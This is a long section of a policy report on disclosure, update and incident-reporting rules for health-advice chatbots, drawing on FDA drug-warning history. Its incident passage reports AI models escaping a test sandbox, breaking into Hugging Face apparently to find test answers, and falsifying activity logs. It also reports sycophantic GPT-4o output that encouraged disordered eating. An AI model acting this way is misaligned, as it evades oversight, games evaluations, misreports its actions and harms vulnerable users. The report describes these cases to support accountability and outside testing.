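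Christine Lu and colleagues (2014) used records from 11 US health plans to compare what happened after the warnings with the earlier trend. In the second year, antidepressant use among adolescents was 31% below the trend, and poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which the researchers used as a stand-in for suicide attempts, were 22% above it. Suicide deaths did not change. Critics replied that the poisoning count is a poor measure because it misses most suicide attempts and includes some poisonings that were not attempts.

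*Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (2024) is a systematic review led by Stephen Soumerai, who had also worked on the 2014 study. The reviewers identified 34 studies, 11 of which met their standards for research design. Howell reports in *The potential danger of unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings* that the reviewers concluded the warnings may have reduced mental health care and increased poisonings and suicide deaths. Only one study had examined whether doctors monitored patients more closely, according to HMP Global Learning Network. Patient Care Online (2024) reports that Soumerai recommended moving the boxed warning to the label's list of routine warnings or removing it.

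*Duty to Warn* defends the warning, arguing that doctors prescribed more cautiously and that young people newly diagnosed with depression became more likely to receive psychotherapy, a reasonable alternative. It also cites evidence that antidepressant use returned to its earlier level within five years. Whitely, Raven and Jureidini (2020) argue in *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians* that opponents of the warning cited studies of population trends misleadingly. *A 10-Year Analysis of the Effects of Media Coverage of Regulatory Warnings* reports that use of the main type of antidepressant doubled in the Netherlands and the UK between 2000 and 2010 despite similar warnings, and fell only temporarily, around periods of intense media coverage.

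Researchers can't tell from the evidence whether the American warning caused deaths. It reached the whole country at once, amid heavy news coverage, so they have no comparable group of young people whose doctors never heard about it. The fall in prescriptions is better established, at least for the first few years. After two decades, there is very little evidence that the warning achieved its purpose of closer monitoring.

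A chatbot notice could also do harm. If the example chatbot's notice alarmed 5% of users in danger into closing the app and seeking no other help, the detector would catch about 475 fewer conversations a month, nearly as many as the 500 it already misses. The 5% is invented, but a deployer could estimate the real figure by showing the notice to a random half of its users first and comparing how many people in each half reached the helpline.

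### How often chatbots add disclaimers

Medical disclaimers seem to have become rarer. Sonali Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked AI models medical questions and found that the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from about 26% for models released in 2022 to about 1% for those released in 2025.

In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) found more disclaimers but no clear trend across generations of models. They gave 41 models 19 short mental health cases, each in three versions, written as if by a clinician, a relative or the person affected. An AI judge then read the 35,055 answers. It found that 11% included a disclaimer that the model was an AI, not a doctor or not qualified to give medical advice, and that 85% included a recommendation to consult a professional. The second figure may be too high, because in a sample that people also checked, they found such a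 recommendation in 74% of answers and the judge found one in 85%.

The 11% average is a poor guide to any one product. Twenty-one models added a disclaimer to fewer than 2% of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus added one to 91% and produced about a fifth of all disclaimers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro included one in about 60% of its answers to patients and relatives, but the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in 1% or fewer. Flathers and colleagues tested the models through APIs without a system prompt, so their results don't include any notices that apps built on these models may display.

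Advice to see a professional appeared in 95% of answers to patients and relatives, so it gave users little information. Two of the 19 cases described ordinary stress and uncomplicated grief three weeks after the death of a spouse. Even if every answer without this advice came from those two cases, about half of the answers to them must still have included it. A user who gets the same advice about grief and about psychosis can't tell from it which is urgent.

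The audit also identified 777 options that models regularly suggested across the cases when users asked whether the models would recommend any medications, therapies, procedures or apps. When asked to rate these options as a first choice, models on average gave 136 of them a negative score, although the answers usually attached conditions. A notice could describe this problem with the wording "This chatbot may suggest a treatment because you asked for one," which would be more informative than "I'm not a doctor."

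### What disclaimers and stated error rates do to trust

Telling people that advice comes from an AI can make them trust it less. Moritz Reis and colleagues (2024) showed 2,280 people medical advice labelled as coming from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by an AI. When the label mentioned AI, people rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it. But such a label lowers trust in good advice as well as bad.

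Wording about a particular answer can be more useful. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people to answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search tool. When the tool's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect, which could have been due to chance.

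In experiments by Ming Yin and colleagues (2019), people's trust in a model depended on both its stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed themselves. Someone who has had fifty sensible answers about sleep may therefore pay little attention to a notice stating a 5% miss rate for suicidal risk, although the quality of a system's sleep advice has almost nothing to do with how well it detects that risk.

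A disclaimer inside an answer also protects only people who see the complete answer. In *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026) note that someone can easily remove the disclaimer before posting the advice in an online forum. In their experiment, people were poor at telling AI advice from human advice, and neither training nor personal experience of the illness helped.

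None of these experiments tested a notice about what a crisis safeguard misses. They support specific wording over general wording, but they don't show that such a notice would make anyone in distress safer.

### Three places to put a warning

| | General disclaimer | Fixed notice | Warning at the risky moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | "I'm not a doctor" | A short text that users see before their first message and can reopen | A message that appears when someone asks about stopping a medicine |
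| Main strength | Costs almost nothing | Can describe what the safeguards miss | Reaches people when they can act on it |
| Main weakness | Doesn't help users tell good advice from bad | Users may skip or forget it | Can't appear if the product fails to recognise the moment |

Research on computer security suggests that the timing and prominence of a warning matter. Serge Egelman and colleagues (2008) sent 60 people simulated phishing emails, imitating those that lure people to fake websites to steal their passwords. When the browser interrupted them with a warning, 79% heeded it. Only one participant heeded a warning that appeared without interrupting. The study is old and small, and leaving a suspicious website is easier than calling a doctor, but the difference is large.

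Chen and colleagues' hospital experiment in China also suggests that warnings attached to particular advice can affect decisions, although the researchers did not test the warnings separately from the rest of the advice.

The helpline banner is itself a warning at the risky moment, but users don't see it in the 500 conversations a month that the detector misses. A product therefore needs both the banner and a fixed notice, which is the only way to tell those users that the absence of a banner doesn't mean they are safe.

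Some risks are easier to recognise than suicidal thoughts. To warn people who want to stop a prescribed medicine, the product only needs to recognise the subject, not judge whether the person is in danger. A financial chatbot could do the same when a user mentions withdrawing a pension. The warnings should still be infrequent, since users who see one in every conversation will probably learn to ignore it.

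### A notice for the example chatbot

The English version below has fewer than 100 words and uses figures from the example chatbot's one-page summary. Users would see it before their first message and could reopen it from any conversation.

> If you may be in danger, call 911. To talk to someone about suicide, call or text 988 at any time.
>
> This AI chatbot shows a crisis line when it detects signs of suicidal thoughts. In tests, it missed these signs about 5% of the time, mostly when people hinted over many messages. If you don't see a crisis line, that does not mean you are safe.
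>
> No person reads this chat. Check with a doctor or pharmacist before changing a prescribed medicine.
>
> Full test results

The notice lists the phone numbers first so that it is still useful to a person in crisis who reads only one line.

The notice gives the detector's 5% miss rate instead of the complete product's 1% because it explains what to conclude when no banner appears. It uses a percentage instead of "1 in 20" because Schwartz and Woloshin found that percentages alone worked as well as percentages combined with frequencies, and sometimes better. The range of uncertainty, 2.7% to 9.0%, goes on the results page.

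The phrase about hints covers eight of the ten misses in the scripted test. The next sentence is probably the most important in the notice, because a safeguard that usually works can give false reassurance when it fails. Someone who describes their plans and sees no banner might conclude that the situation isn't serious.

Users may also think that staff are watching and would step in. With this product, nobody is watching, so the notice includes that fact. The sentence about medicines comes from the summary's list of uses for which people should not rely on the chatbot.

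The notice leaves out the deployer's other known failures. Health professionals told the Reagan-Udall Foundation that long lists of side effects overwhelm patients, and they preferred to focus on common risks that people can act on. The notice links to everything else, but anything essential should be in the notice itself. In the foundation's poll, 67% of people said they would probably scan a code on a medicine for more information, but only a third had ever done so.

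The Spanish version needs its own wording, not just a translation. It should give the 12% miss rate and mention that the detector misses some Spanish idioms. Spanish-language users see the helpline at all times, so the sentence about not seeing a crisis line would make no sense to them. The notice should instead tell them that the line stays on the screen whether or not the chatbot has detected a risk.

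Before using either version, the deployer should test it on people who resemble its users, including teenagers. It could randomly show some of them the notice and others a general disclaimer, then ask what they would conclude if they told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts and no crisis line appeared. The test can be small, since the first facts box trial found its 37-point difference with only 231 participants. If many readers of the notice answer that they must be safe, the deployer should rewrite it.

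### Labelling AI like a prescription drug

Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT and Elaine Nsoesie of Boston University have proposed labels for medical AI modelled on prescription drug labels. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Ghassemi says a label should state when, where and how a model is meant to be used. It would also list the model's "ingredients", meaning its training data, along with completed studies, possible side effects, and approved and unapproved uses. Developers and deployers would write the first version, and someone would check their claims before the model went into use. Ghassemi also expects developers to build a model more carefully if they have to disclose its limits.

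The comparison works best for a model with one job, such as predicting sepsis. Ghassemi acknowledges that time and place are less informative for generative models, which can do many things, and would therefore put more weight on approved and unapproved uses. A hospital might approve a model for suggesting billing codes but not for deciding which patients see a specialist.

A hospital can enforce that distinction among its staff, but a general chatbot has no doctor or pharmacist between it and the user. People can ask it about a rash, a lease and a pension in the same conversation. The FDA refused to require facts boxes partly because it found no standard format that would work for all drugs, including those with several approved uses and many trials. A general chatbot has thousands of uses, so it would be even harder to cover in one box.

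Schwartz and Woloshin's solution was a separate box for each use, and chatbot deployers could do the same. A general chatbot might have one short notice for suicidal crisis, another for medicines and another for investments, and show each when the subject comes up. The deployer could start with the subjects where bad advice does the most damage and would not need a notice for every possible question. It could write "not measured" where it has no test results. The example chatbot needs only one notice because its deployer offers it for a narrow range of questions.

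Chatbots also change faster than drugs. A drug's ingredients stay the same for years, so it is practical for the FDA to approve the wording of each label. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 was ChatGPT's default for seven weeks, while the FDA's proposal for a one-page patient guide had been pending for more than three years by July 2026. A regulator that tried to approve every chatbot notice in advance would often be approving text about a product that no longer existed. It could instead test and approve a standard template once and require each deployer to fill in the figures for the version it is running.

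## Updating the disclosure and reporting harm after release

The example chatbot's one-page summary describes version 2026-11-A. If the deployer rewrites the chatbot's instructions a week later, the summary no longer describes the product in use. A disclosure rule therefore has to specify when the deployer must test again and publish new figures, and give people a way to report harm that no test predicted. The FDA has procedures for both, while AI companies still do most of this voluntarily.

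### What changes after launch

The model can change while its name stays the same. ChatGPT's GPT-4o went through five major updates in about a year, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A company can change the system prompt much faster, since this only requires editing text. Anthropic largely fixed Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5's weaker responses to discussions of self-harm by changing the system prompt. A company can also change a detector just by altering the score at which it reacts.

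Licensing the model creates another problem for the example chatbot's deployer. If the deployer's software requests the model by a general name instead of a dated version, the developer can replace the model without the deployer changing anything.

Memory changes the product for each user. OpenAI found that stored memories sometimes made flattery worse, though it had no evidence that they did so in general. Performance can also drift when nobody has changed the software, as *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out about generative AI in medicine. For instance, if teenagers start using new slang for self-harm, an unchanged detector will miss more cases.

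### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users over April 24 and 25, 2025. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including some meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data.

The change that attracted most attention was a new reward signal, which OpenAI based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. During this stage of training, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. Users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

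Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests of ability and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests focused on malicious users but included some high-stakes questions about suicide and health. It also gave the new version to a few users, who seemed to like it. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured it.

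The only warning came from OpenAI's own expert testers, some of whom thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable numbers and released the update because the trial users liked it. It later said this was "the wrong call". A trial that measures whether users like a product is a poor way to detect flattery, because people enjoy being flattered.

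Users soon complained. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that one of them, pretending to have an eating disorder, asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

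Someone who asked ChatGPT for advice that week could therefore have reached the old model, the new model, or the new model with emergency instructions. All three were called GPT-4o, so a researcher who later received a harmful transcript could not tell from the name which version produced it.

OpenAI first explained GPT-4o's sycophancy on April 29, blaming too much focus on short-term feedback, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). The software developer Simon Willison criticised this explanation as "relatively thin". In his blog post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), he compared OpenAI's longer account of May 2 to a good report on a technical outage.

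In that account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release, even when the evidence was only qualitative. It planned to test some updates on volunteers first. It admitted that it had not announced the update, because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes had contained too little information. It said it would announce even small updates in future and explain their known limitations.

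OpenAI kept at least the promise about testing. The GPT-5 system card of August 2025 included a sycophancy test, on which GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 (lower is better). But that version of GPT-5 still failed most of the tests on psychosis and mania that OpenAI wrote later. Adding a test for a known problem does not reveal new ones. A public list of the tests behind each release would have helped more in April, because an outsider could have noticed that it had no test for sycophancy.

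### Pre-agreed changes to medical devices

Makers of AI medical devices also want to improve their products without a full review each time. The FDA lets them submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the original application. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the changes the maker expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their possible benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can introduce those changes without a new application.

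*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes such an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease. The plan required the new version to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. The maker had to test it on patients whose data had not been used in retraining, and compare subgroup results with the previous version's to confirm that the update had not made the device worse for any subgroup.

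*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) notes that if a change fails its own criteria, the FDA recommends that the maker record the failure and not introduce the change. The public summary should list the planned changes, the tests, the required performance and how the maker will inform users, according to *Predetermined Change Control Plans*. Al-Faruque (2024) reports in *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification on version control* that the FDA added a section on version control when it finalised the guidance in December 2024.

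These plans are still uncommon. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 had one, and 15 of those 28 were in radiology. The plans also work better for a device with one task and two error rates than for a general chatbot, whose maker can't list in advance everything an update might affect.

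The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI suggests repeating benchmarks periodically, having clinicians review samples of the output, and watching for declining performance, according to Lenz. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* stresses that the paper is neither policy nor draft guidance. The discussion paper leaves open how much evidence a company needs when an AI judge has selected the update, as *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out. A deployer that uses an AI judge to pick its next version should have people grade the final test, or flaws the judge can't detect will end up in the product.

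### What an update rule should require

SB 53, California's law on frontier models, requires a new report when a developer substantially modifies a model. But each large developer describes in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to be subtle, so under a similar rule a company could honestly conclude that such an update needed no new disclosure. A rule for deployers should instead list which parts of the product require a new disclosure when they change.

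| What changes | Before release | On the day of release |
|---|---|---|
| Model, including a replacement by its developer | Repeat all safeguard tests | New version identifier, log entry and summary |
| System prompt, memory feature or amount of reasoning | Repeat the crisis tests and any others the change could affect | New identifier, log entry and any changed figures |
| Detector or its threshold | Repeat the tests of miss rate and false alarm rate | New identifier, log entry, changed figures and user notice |
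| Age check, languages or intended users | Test the groups affected | New identifier, log entry and summary |
| Urgent safety fix | None | New identifier and log entry, with "not measured" until the deployer has tested it |
| Colours, layout and other changes that don't affect advice or safeguards | None | Nothing |

The version identifier should appear in every conversation and in any transcript the user saves. A date isn't enough, because companies often run two versions at once to compare them. The identifier can't cover what the chatbot remembers about each user, but it should show which version of the memory feature was running. The tests should also include users with a relevant history.

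The change log should list every version in order, with the dates it ran, what changed, and which figures got better or worse. Old summaries should stay online because harm that happens in January may not be reported until March. Deployers who worry that publishing their prompts or thresholds would help people evade the safeguards could keep the exact text private, describe the change in a sentence, and publish a digital fingerprint of the file, as with the conversations in the test register.

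Deployers should also repeat the crisis tests every three months, even when they have changed nothing. This would catch cases where the developer has replaced the model without notice. Some of the test conversations must be new each time, because a fixed set can't show whether the model understands new slang.

### An update to the example chatbot

Users of the example chatbot complain about unneeded helpline banners, so the deployer makes the detector less sensitive. The new version lowers the false alarm rate from 2% to 1% but raises the miss rate from 5% to 8%.

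| Each month, out of 1,000,000 conversations | Version 2026-11-A | Version 2027-02-A |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous conversations caught | 9,500 | 9,200 |
| Dangerous conversations missed | 500 | 800 |
| False alerts | 19,800 | 9,900 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 32% | 48% |

The deployer could truthfully announce that it had halved false alarms and raised its referral accuracy, the figure in Colorado's draft rules. User satisfaction would probably improve too, because thousands fewer people would see an unnecessary banner, and the extra 300 people missed would not know they should have seen one. The responses of OpenAI's trial users in April 2025 were an equally bad guide to harm.

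The new version would still pass the deployer's own test, which allows a miss rate of up to 8%. Its detector misses 16 of 200 scripted conversations, or exactly 8%. The Fibresolve plan is stricter because it also compares the update with the version it replaces.

If the deployer tested the versions on separate sets of 200 conversations, the rise from 10 misses to 16 could easily be due to chance. The 95% interval for the change in the miss rate runs from a fall of about 2 percentage points to a rise of about 8. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 8% would require about 1,060 conversations per version.

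Running both versions on the same 200 new conversations takes less work. Suppose the new version misses the same ten cases as the old one, plus six that the old one caught. If the versions were equally good, either would be equally likely to miss a case that only one of them caught, so the chance that the new version would miss all six is 1 in 64. The deployer should treat the new version as worse unless a larger test shows otherwise.

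It would then publish the following:

| Date | What the deployer publishes |
|---|---|
| February 1, 2027, before the first run | An entry in the test register, with the 8% pass mark and a planned comparison with version 2026-11-A |
| February 8, the day of release | The test results, a change log entry, a new one-page summary and a new user notice. Returning users see the changed figure once |
| March 10 | An audit of 6,000 random conversations with the new version |
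| May 8, and every three months after that | Repeated crisis tests, with counts of detections, referrals and complaints |

The log entry could read:

> **2027-02-A, released February 8, 2027.** We made the crisis detector less sensitive because users complained about unneeded crisis lines. It now shows about half as many, but in tests it missed 8% of dangerous conversations, up from 5%. We expect it to miss about 800 a month instead of 500.

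The March audit would probably include only about 60 dangerous conversations, of which the detector would miss about five instead of three. That sample could reveal a large drop in the detector's performance, but it would be too small to confirm a change of three percentage points.

The deployer would also have to defend the decision in its summary, which would be difficult because the update spares users only 33 unneeded banners for each additional person it misses. A disclosure rule can't stop a deployer from making a bad trade, but it would require the deployer to report the 300 missed people along with the improvement.

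### How drug and device harms reach the FDA

Some failures will get past every test, and the public then depends on reports of harm. The FDA's database for drugs, FAERS, holds more than 30 million reports. Drug companies must report within 15 days any side effect that is both serious and unexpected. Reporting is voluntary for doctors and patients. MAUDE is the equivalent database for medical devices, and the FDA receives more than two million device reports a year. Manufacturers usually have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause one.

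These reports do catch dangers that trials missed. Judy Staffa and colleagues (2002) at the FDA counted 31 US deaths from muscle breakdown among people taking the cholesterol drug cerivastatin, which Bayer had withdrawn in 2001. They calculated 3.16 reported deaths per million prescriptions, compared with at most 0.19 for any rival drug. Jean Lester and colleagues (2013) found that these reports contributed to 52% of the safety changes to drug labels in 2010.

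However, most harms never reach a database. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported. Neither FAERS nor MAUDE records how many people used a product without trouble, so nobody can calculate a rate of harm from the reports alone. Staffa and colleagues needed separate prescription data to calculate theirs.

Publicity also distorts the counts, because it can multiply reports without a matching rise in danger. Between 2011 and April 2021, the FDA received 30 reports of crumbling foam in Philips breathing machines. Philips then warned the public and recalled the machines, and within three years the FDA had more than 116,000. The earlier count was low partly because Philips had withheld more than 3,700 complaints, ProPublica and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette reported in 2023.

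For years the FDA kept many device reports out of public view by letting some manufacturers send summaries to an internal database instead of filing individual reports in MAUDE, its public database. Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News revealed in 2019 that the internal database had received at least 1.1 million reports since 2016. For surgical staplers, MAUDE showed 84 injuries or malfunctions in 2016, while the internal database had nearly 10,000. A surgeon who checked MAUDE before choosing a stapler would have been badly misled. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released about 5.7 million of the reports.

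### AI incidents that nobody had to report

California's SB 53 created a reporting duty for AI, but its definition of a "critical safety incident" is narrow. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law, lists four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, causes harm
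- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured
- a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour

A developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

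In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the answers to their test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet, reports that about 700 AI agents took part in the attack and that agents falsified parts of their activity logs. A state official told a legislative hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. SB 53 also did not cover break-ins that Anthropic and Meta disclosed.

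Nobody had died or been injured, which rules out two of the four categories. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That exclusion is less clear from the law's text, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of its own staff. Even if the exclusion didn't apply, the state would have had to show that the falsified logs revealed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

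Voluntary disclosure can be detailed and still omit the information a regulator most needs. The public learned about the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. According to Mission Local, OpenAI also let outside researchers investigate, but it limited them to 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked.

In August OpenAI asked California to widen the law it had opposed the year before. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could break through another organisation's security and expose its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). Darren Kimura, whose company specialises in AI control systems, argued that the cost of the protections could shield OpenAI from smaller rivals, but accepted that they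 might also be necessary (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The proposal would not extend the law to bad advice.

Even reportable incidents will stay largely hidden. People can't obtain the reports through public records requests, and companies may have trade secrets redacted from the copies that legislators see, according to CalMatters (2025). The state's first annual report on these incidents, due on January 1, 2027, will contain only anonymised totals. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, concludes that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. A rule on advice should also ensure that the public receives enough information, so that it doesn't repeat the FDA's mistake with staplers.

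### Regular figures from deployers

No major deployer appears to publish regular figures on crisis detections, referrals or complaints about harmful advice. OpenAI's October 2025 estimates of how many users show signs of suicidal planning or psychosis came in a single announcement. The first regular referral counts will probably be those California requires from July 2027.

OpenAI disclosed that it had sent 75,027 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2025, and Anthropic regularly publishes how many accounts it bans and how many appeals succeed. They could publish counts of crisis referrals in the same way.

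Each quarter, a deployer should publish, for every version, the number of conversations, detections, referrals, complaints about harmful advice and reports of serious harm. Within 15 days, it should report to the regulator any death or serious injury that may be linked to the chatbot's advice. US drug rules and SB 53 both set the same limit. Relatives and doctors need to be able to file reports too, because the person harmed may be unable to. A public entry would give the version identifier, the type of advice and the outcome, but not the conversation.

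A deployer can easily provide the denominator that FAERS and MAUDE lack, in this case the number of conversations. If the example chatbot's deployer received 12 reports of serious harm in a quarter with 3,000,000 conversations, the reported rate would be four per million conversations. If people reported only 6% of cases, as in the median drug study, the true number of cases would be about 200. Nobody yet knows what share of chatbot harms people report, so a low count should not reassure anyone.

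## Checking and enforcing what deployers disclose

The deployer of the example chatbot wrote every figure in its summary, its register entries and its quarterly reports. If nobody checks these figures, a low miss rate may mean that the detector works, or that the deployer made a mistake or lied. OpenAI's first HealthBench scores for Astra, for example, were wrong because of an honest mistake.

Suppose 100 deployers publish miss rates. Half have good detectors, which miss 5% of dangerous conversations, and half have poor ones, which miss 20%. Every deployer with a good detector reports 5%, but so do half of those with poor detectors. A school that picks a chatbot because of its 5% figure has a one-in-three chance of getting a poor detector (25 of 75). If fear of inspection cuts the share of deployers with poor detectors who report falsely from a half to a tenth, the chance drops to one in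 eleven (5 of 55). The proportions are invented, but they illustrate why checking a few deployers makes everyone's figures more informative.

### Re-running the published tests

The easiest check is to repeat the deployer's own test. Running the same conversations on the same version shows whether the deployer reported its results correctly. Running new conversations that fit the same description shows whether the detector does well only on the conversations the deployer tuned it for.

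A moderately worse result doesn't prove the deployer's statement false, though. The example chatbot's detector missed 10 of 200 conversations, and an outsider who wrote 200 new ones would need to find about 21 misses for the difference to be statistically significant by the usual test. If the gap is smaller, a regulator should run a bigger test.

A regulator could test 100 chatbots with VERA-MH for about $22,000, so cost is a small obstacle. The bigger problem used to be that outsiders had no published tests to repeat. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that no company published reproducible tests of how well its safeguards worked. Public tests such as VERA-MH and Transluce's simulated users have partly filled that gap, but companies still keep most of their own test conversations private.

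### Five barriers to testing the product people use

Re-running a test through an API checks the model and perhaps little else. Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Black Box*, tried to test consumer health chatbots in the form patients use. They wanted to know whether the chatbots answer different people differently, and whether they flatter them. They invented users who differed in location, browsing context, beliefs and social circumstances, and turned established questionnaires, such as one on attitudes to vaccination, into conversations of several turns. They ran into five barriers:

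1. Simple factual questions produced stable answers, which hid flattery that emerged later in a conversation. A better test might follow a patient who keeps playing down chest pain.
2. The researchers didn't know which signals affected the answers. Location, cookies, account history, memory and subscription level were all possible, and they couldn't always reset a session to a clean start.
3. Terms of service, rate limits and bot detection restricted large-scale testing in a browser. The API is easier to use but may lack the app's memory and safety layers.
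4. Marking answers as right or wrong missed tone, framing and omissions. AI judges can mark at scale, but they may share the chatbot's taste for agreeable answers.
5. The chatbots changed without traceable version identifiers, so nobody could reliably repeat a test.

The paper doesn't name the chatbots it tested or give any counts, so it can't show how often these barriers stop research or which companies are worst. Other researchers have got around some of these barriers. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella paid people for their chat histories, and Transluce negotiated access with the companies. But buying chat histories can't test a product before release, and negotiated access needs the company's consent.

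Companies could remove three barriers by disclosing the unknown signals, allowing access and making versions traceable. Even with their full cooperation, writing good questions and marking the answers fairly would still be hard.

Gorijavolu and colleagues ask for four reforms. Developers should disclose which kinds of user signal can influence health answers, but need not reveal their algorithms. Products should display stable version identifiers and have useful change logs. Companies should let independent teams test the equivalent of the browser version at scale, with privacy safeguards and records of what the testers did. Regulators should expect companies to monitor health answers after release, as the FDA can require for certain medical devices.

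The first reform would take little work. The example chatbot's deployer could meet it by adding one line to the summary: "Answers may depend on your age, your language and what you have told the chatbot before."

### Protecting outside testers

To test a crisis safeguard, a researcher usually has to pretend to be in danger or ask for something the chatbot should refuse. Either may break the deployer's terms of service. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing work in the public interest. Their evidence comes from their own and their colleagues' experience, and they admit that it leaves out people who were deterred from trying. The policies they reviewed are also more than two years old.

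"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue anyone who tests its system in good faith and follows published rules. The company can't be the only judge of good faith. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend these testers' accounts, and offers an independent appeal for any suspended by mistake. In return, testers must avoid harming users, stop if they come across private data, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

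One objection is that anyone who misuses a chatbot could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on what the person did, which a court can examine afterwards. This works less well for suspensions than for lawsuits, because a company may have to decide within minutes whether to block an account. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest that universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance and give them access through keys that the company can trace to the approving organisation, which would be responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for research on Meta's user data.

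Giving approved researchers only a special API would bring back the interface problem. They need the finished app, with its detector and banners. They also need some unmarked accounts, since a deployer that recognises testers could treat them better. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests for years because their software recognised the test.

A tester who pretends to be suicidal in ChatGPT through an unmarked account could take up the time of staff who review alerts and are trying to reach a real user within an hour. Testers should therefore run most conversations through marked accounts and a small number, perhaps 40, through unmarked ones. If the results differ widely, the regulator should find out why.

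OpenAI widened its safe harbour to cover academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal, so companies may offer some of this protection voluntarily. A rule on advice-giving AI should still make it compulsory, because deployers with weak safeguards have the most reason to refuse.

The rule should also shorten the customary 90 days that testers wait before publishing a fault. The custom comes from computer security, where publishing a flaw can help attackers. If a fault in the example chatbot hid the banner in 1% of dangerous conversations, about 300 people would miss the banner during those 90 days. Two weeks seems long enough for most faults of this kind, and the deployer can warn users sooner. The tester should also send the report to the model's developer, because other deployers may have licensed the same model.

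### Which interface has which safeguard

A dispute over AI voting advice in autumn 2026 depended on a fact that the companies could have published. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, described a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search, using questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

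Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, as NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026). The testers said they got comparable results on the web. If so, inactive safeguards explain little of the error rate. Either the same safeguards were running in both places, or the web version's extra safeguards made little difference, which would be worse for voters than a badly designed test.

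Other testers face the same uncertainty. In June, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni put 2,400 questions to six models for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). They used APIs for five of them and warn that voters might see different answers in the apps. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of ordinary voting questions in English, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64%. By October, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), the ChatGPT app was supplying voting information compiled with election officials. An API test would be fair to a deployer whose app adds nothing to the model, but it would probably miss this safeguard and so could make ChatGPT look worse than it is.

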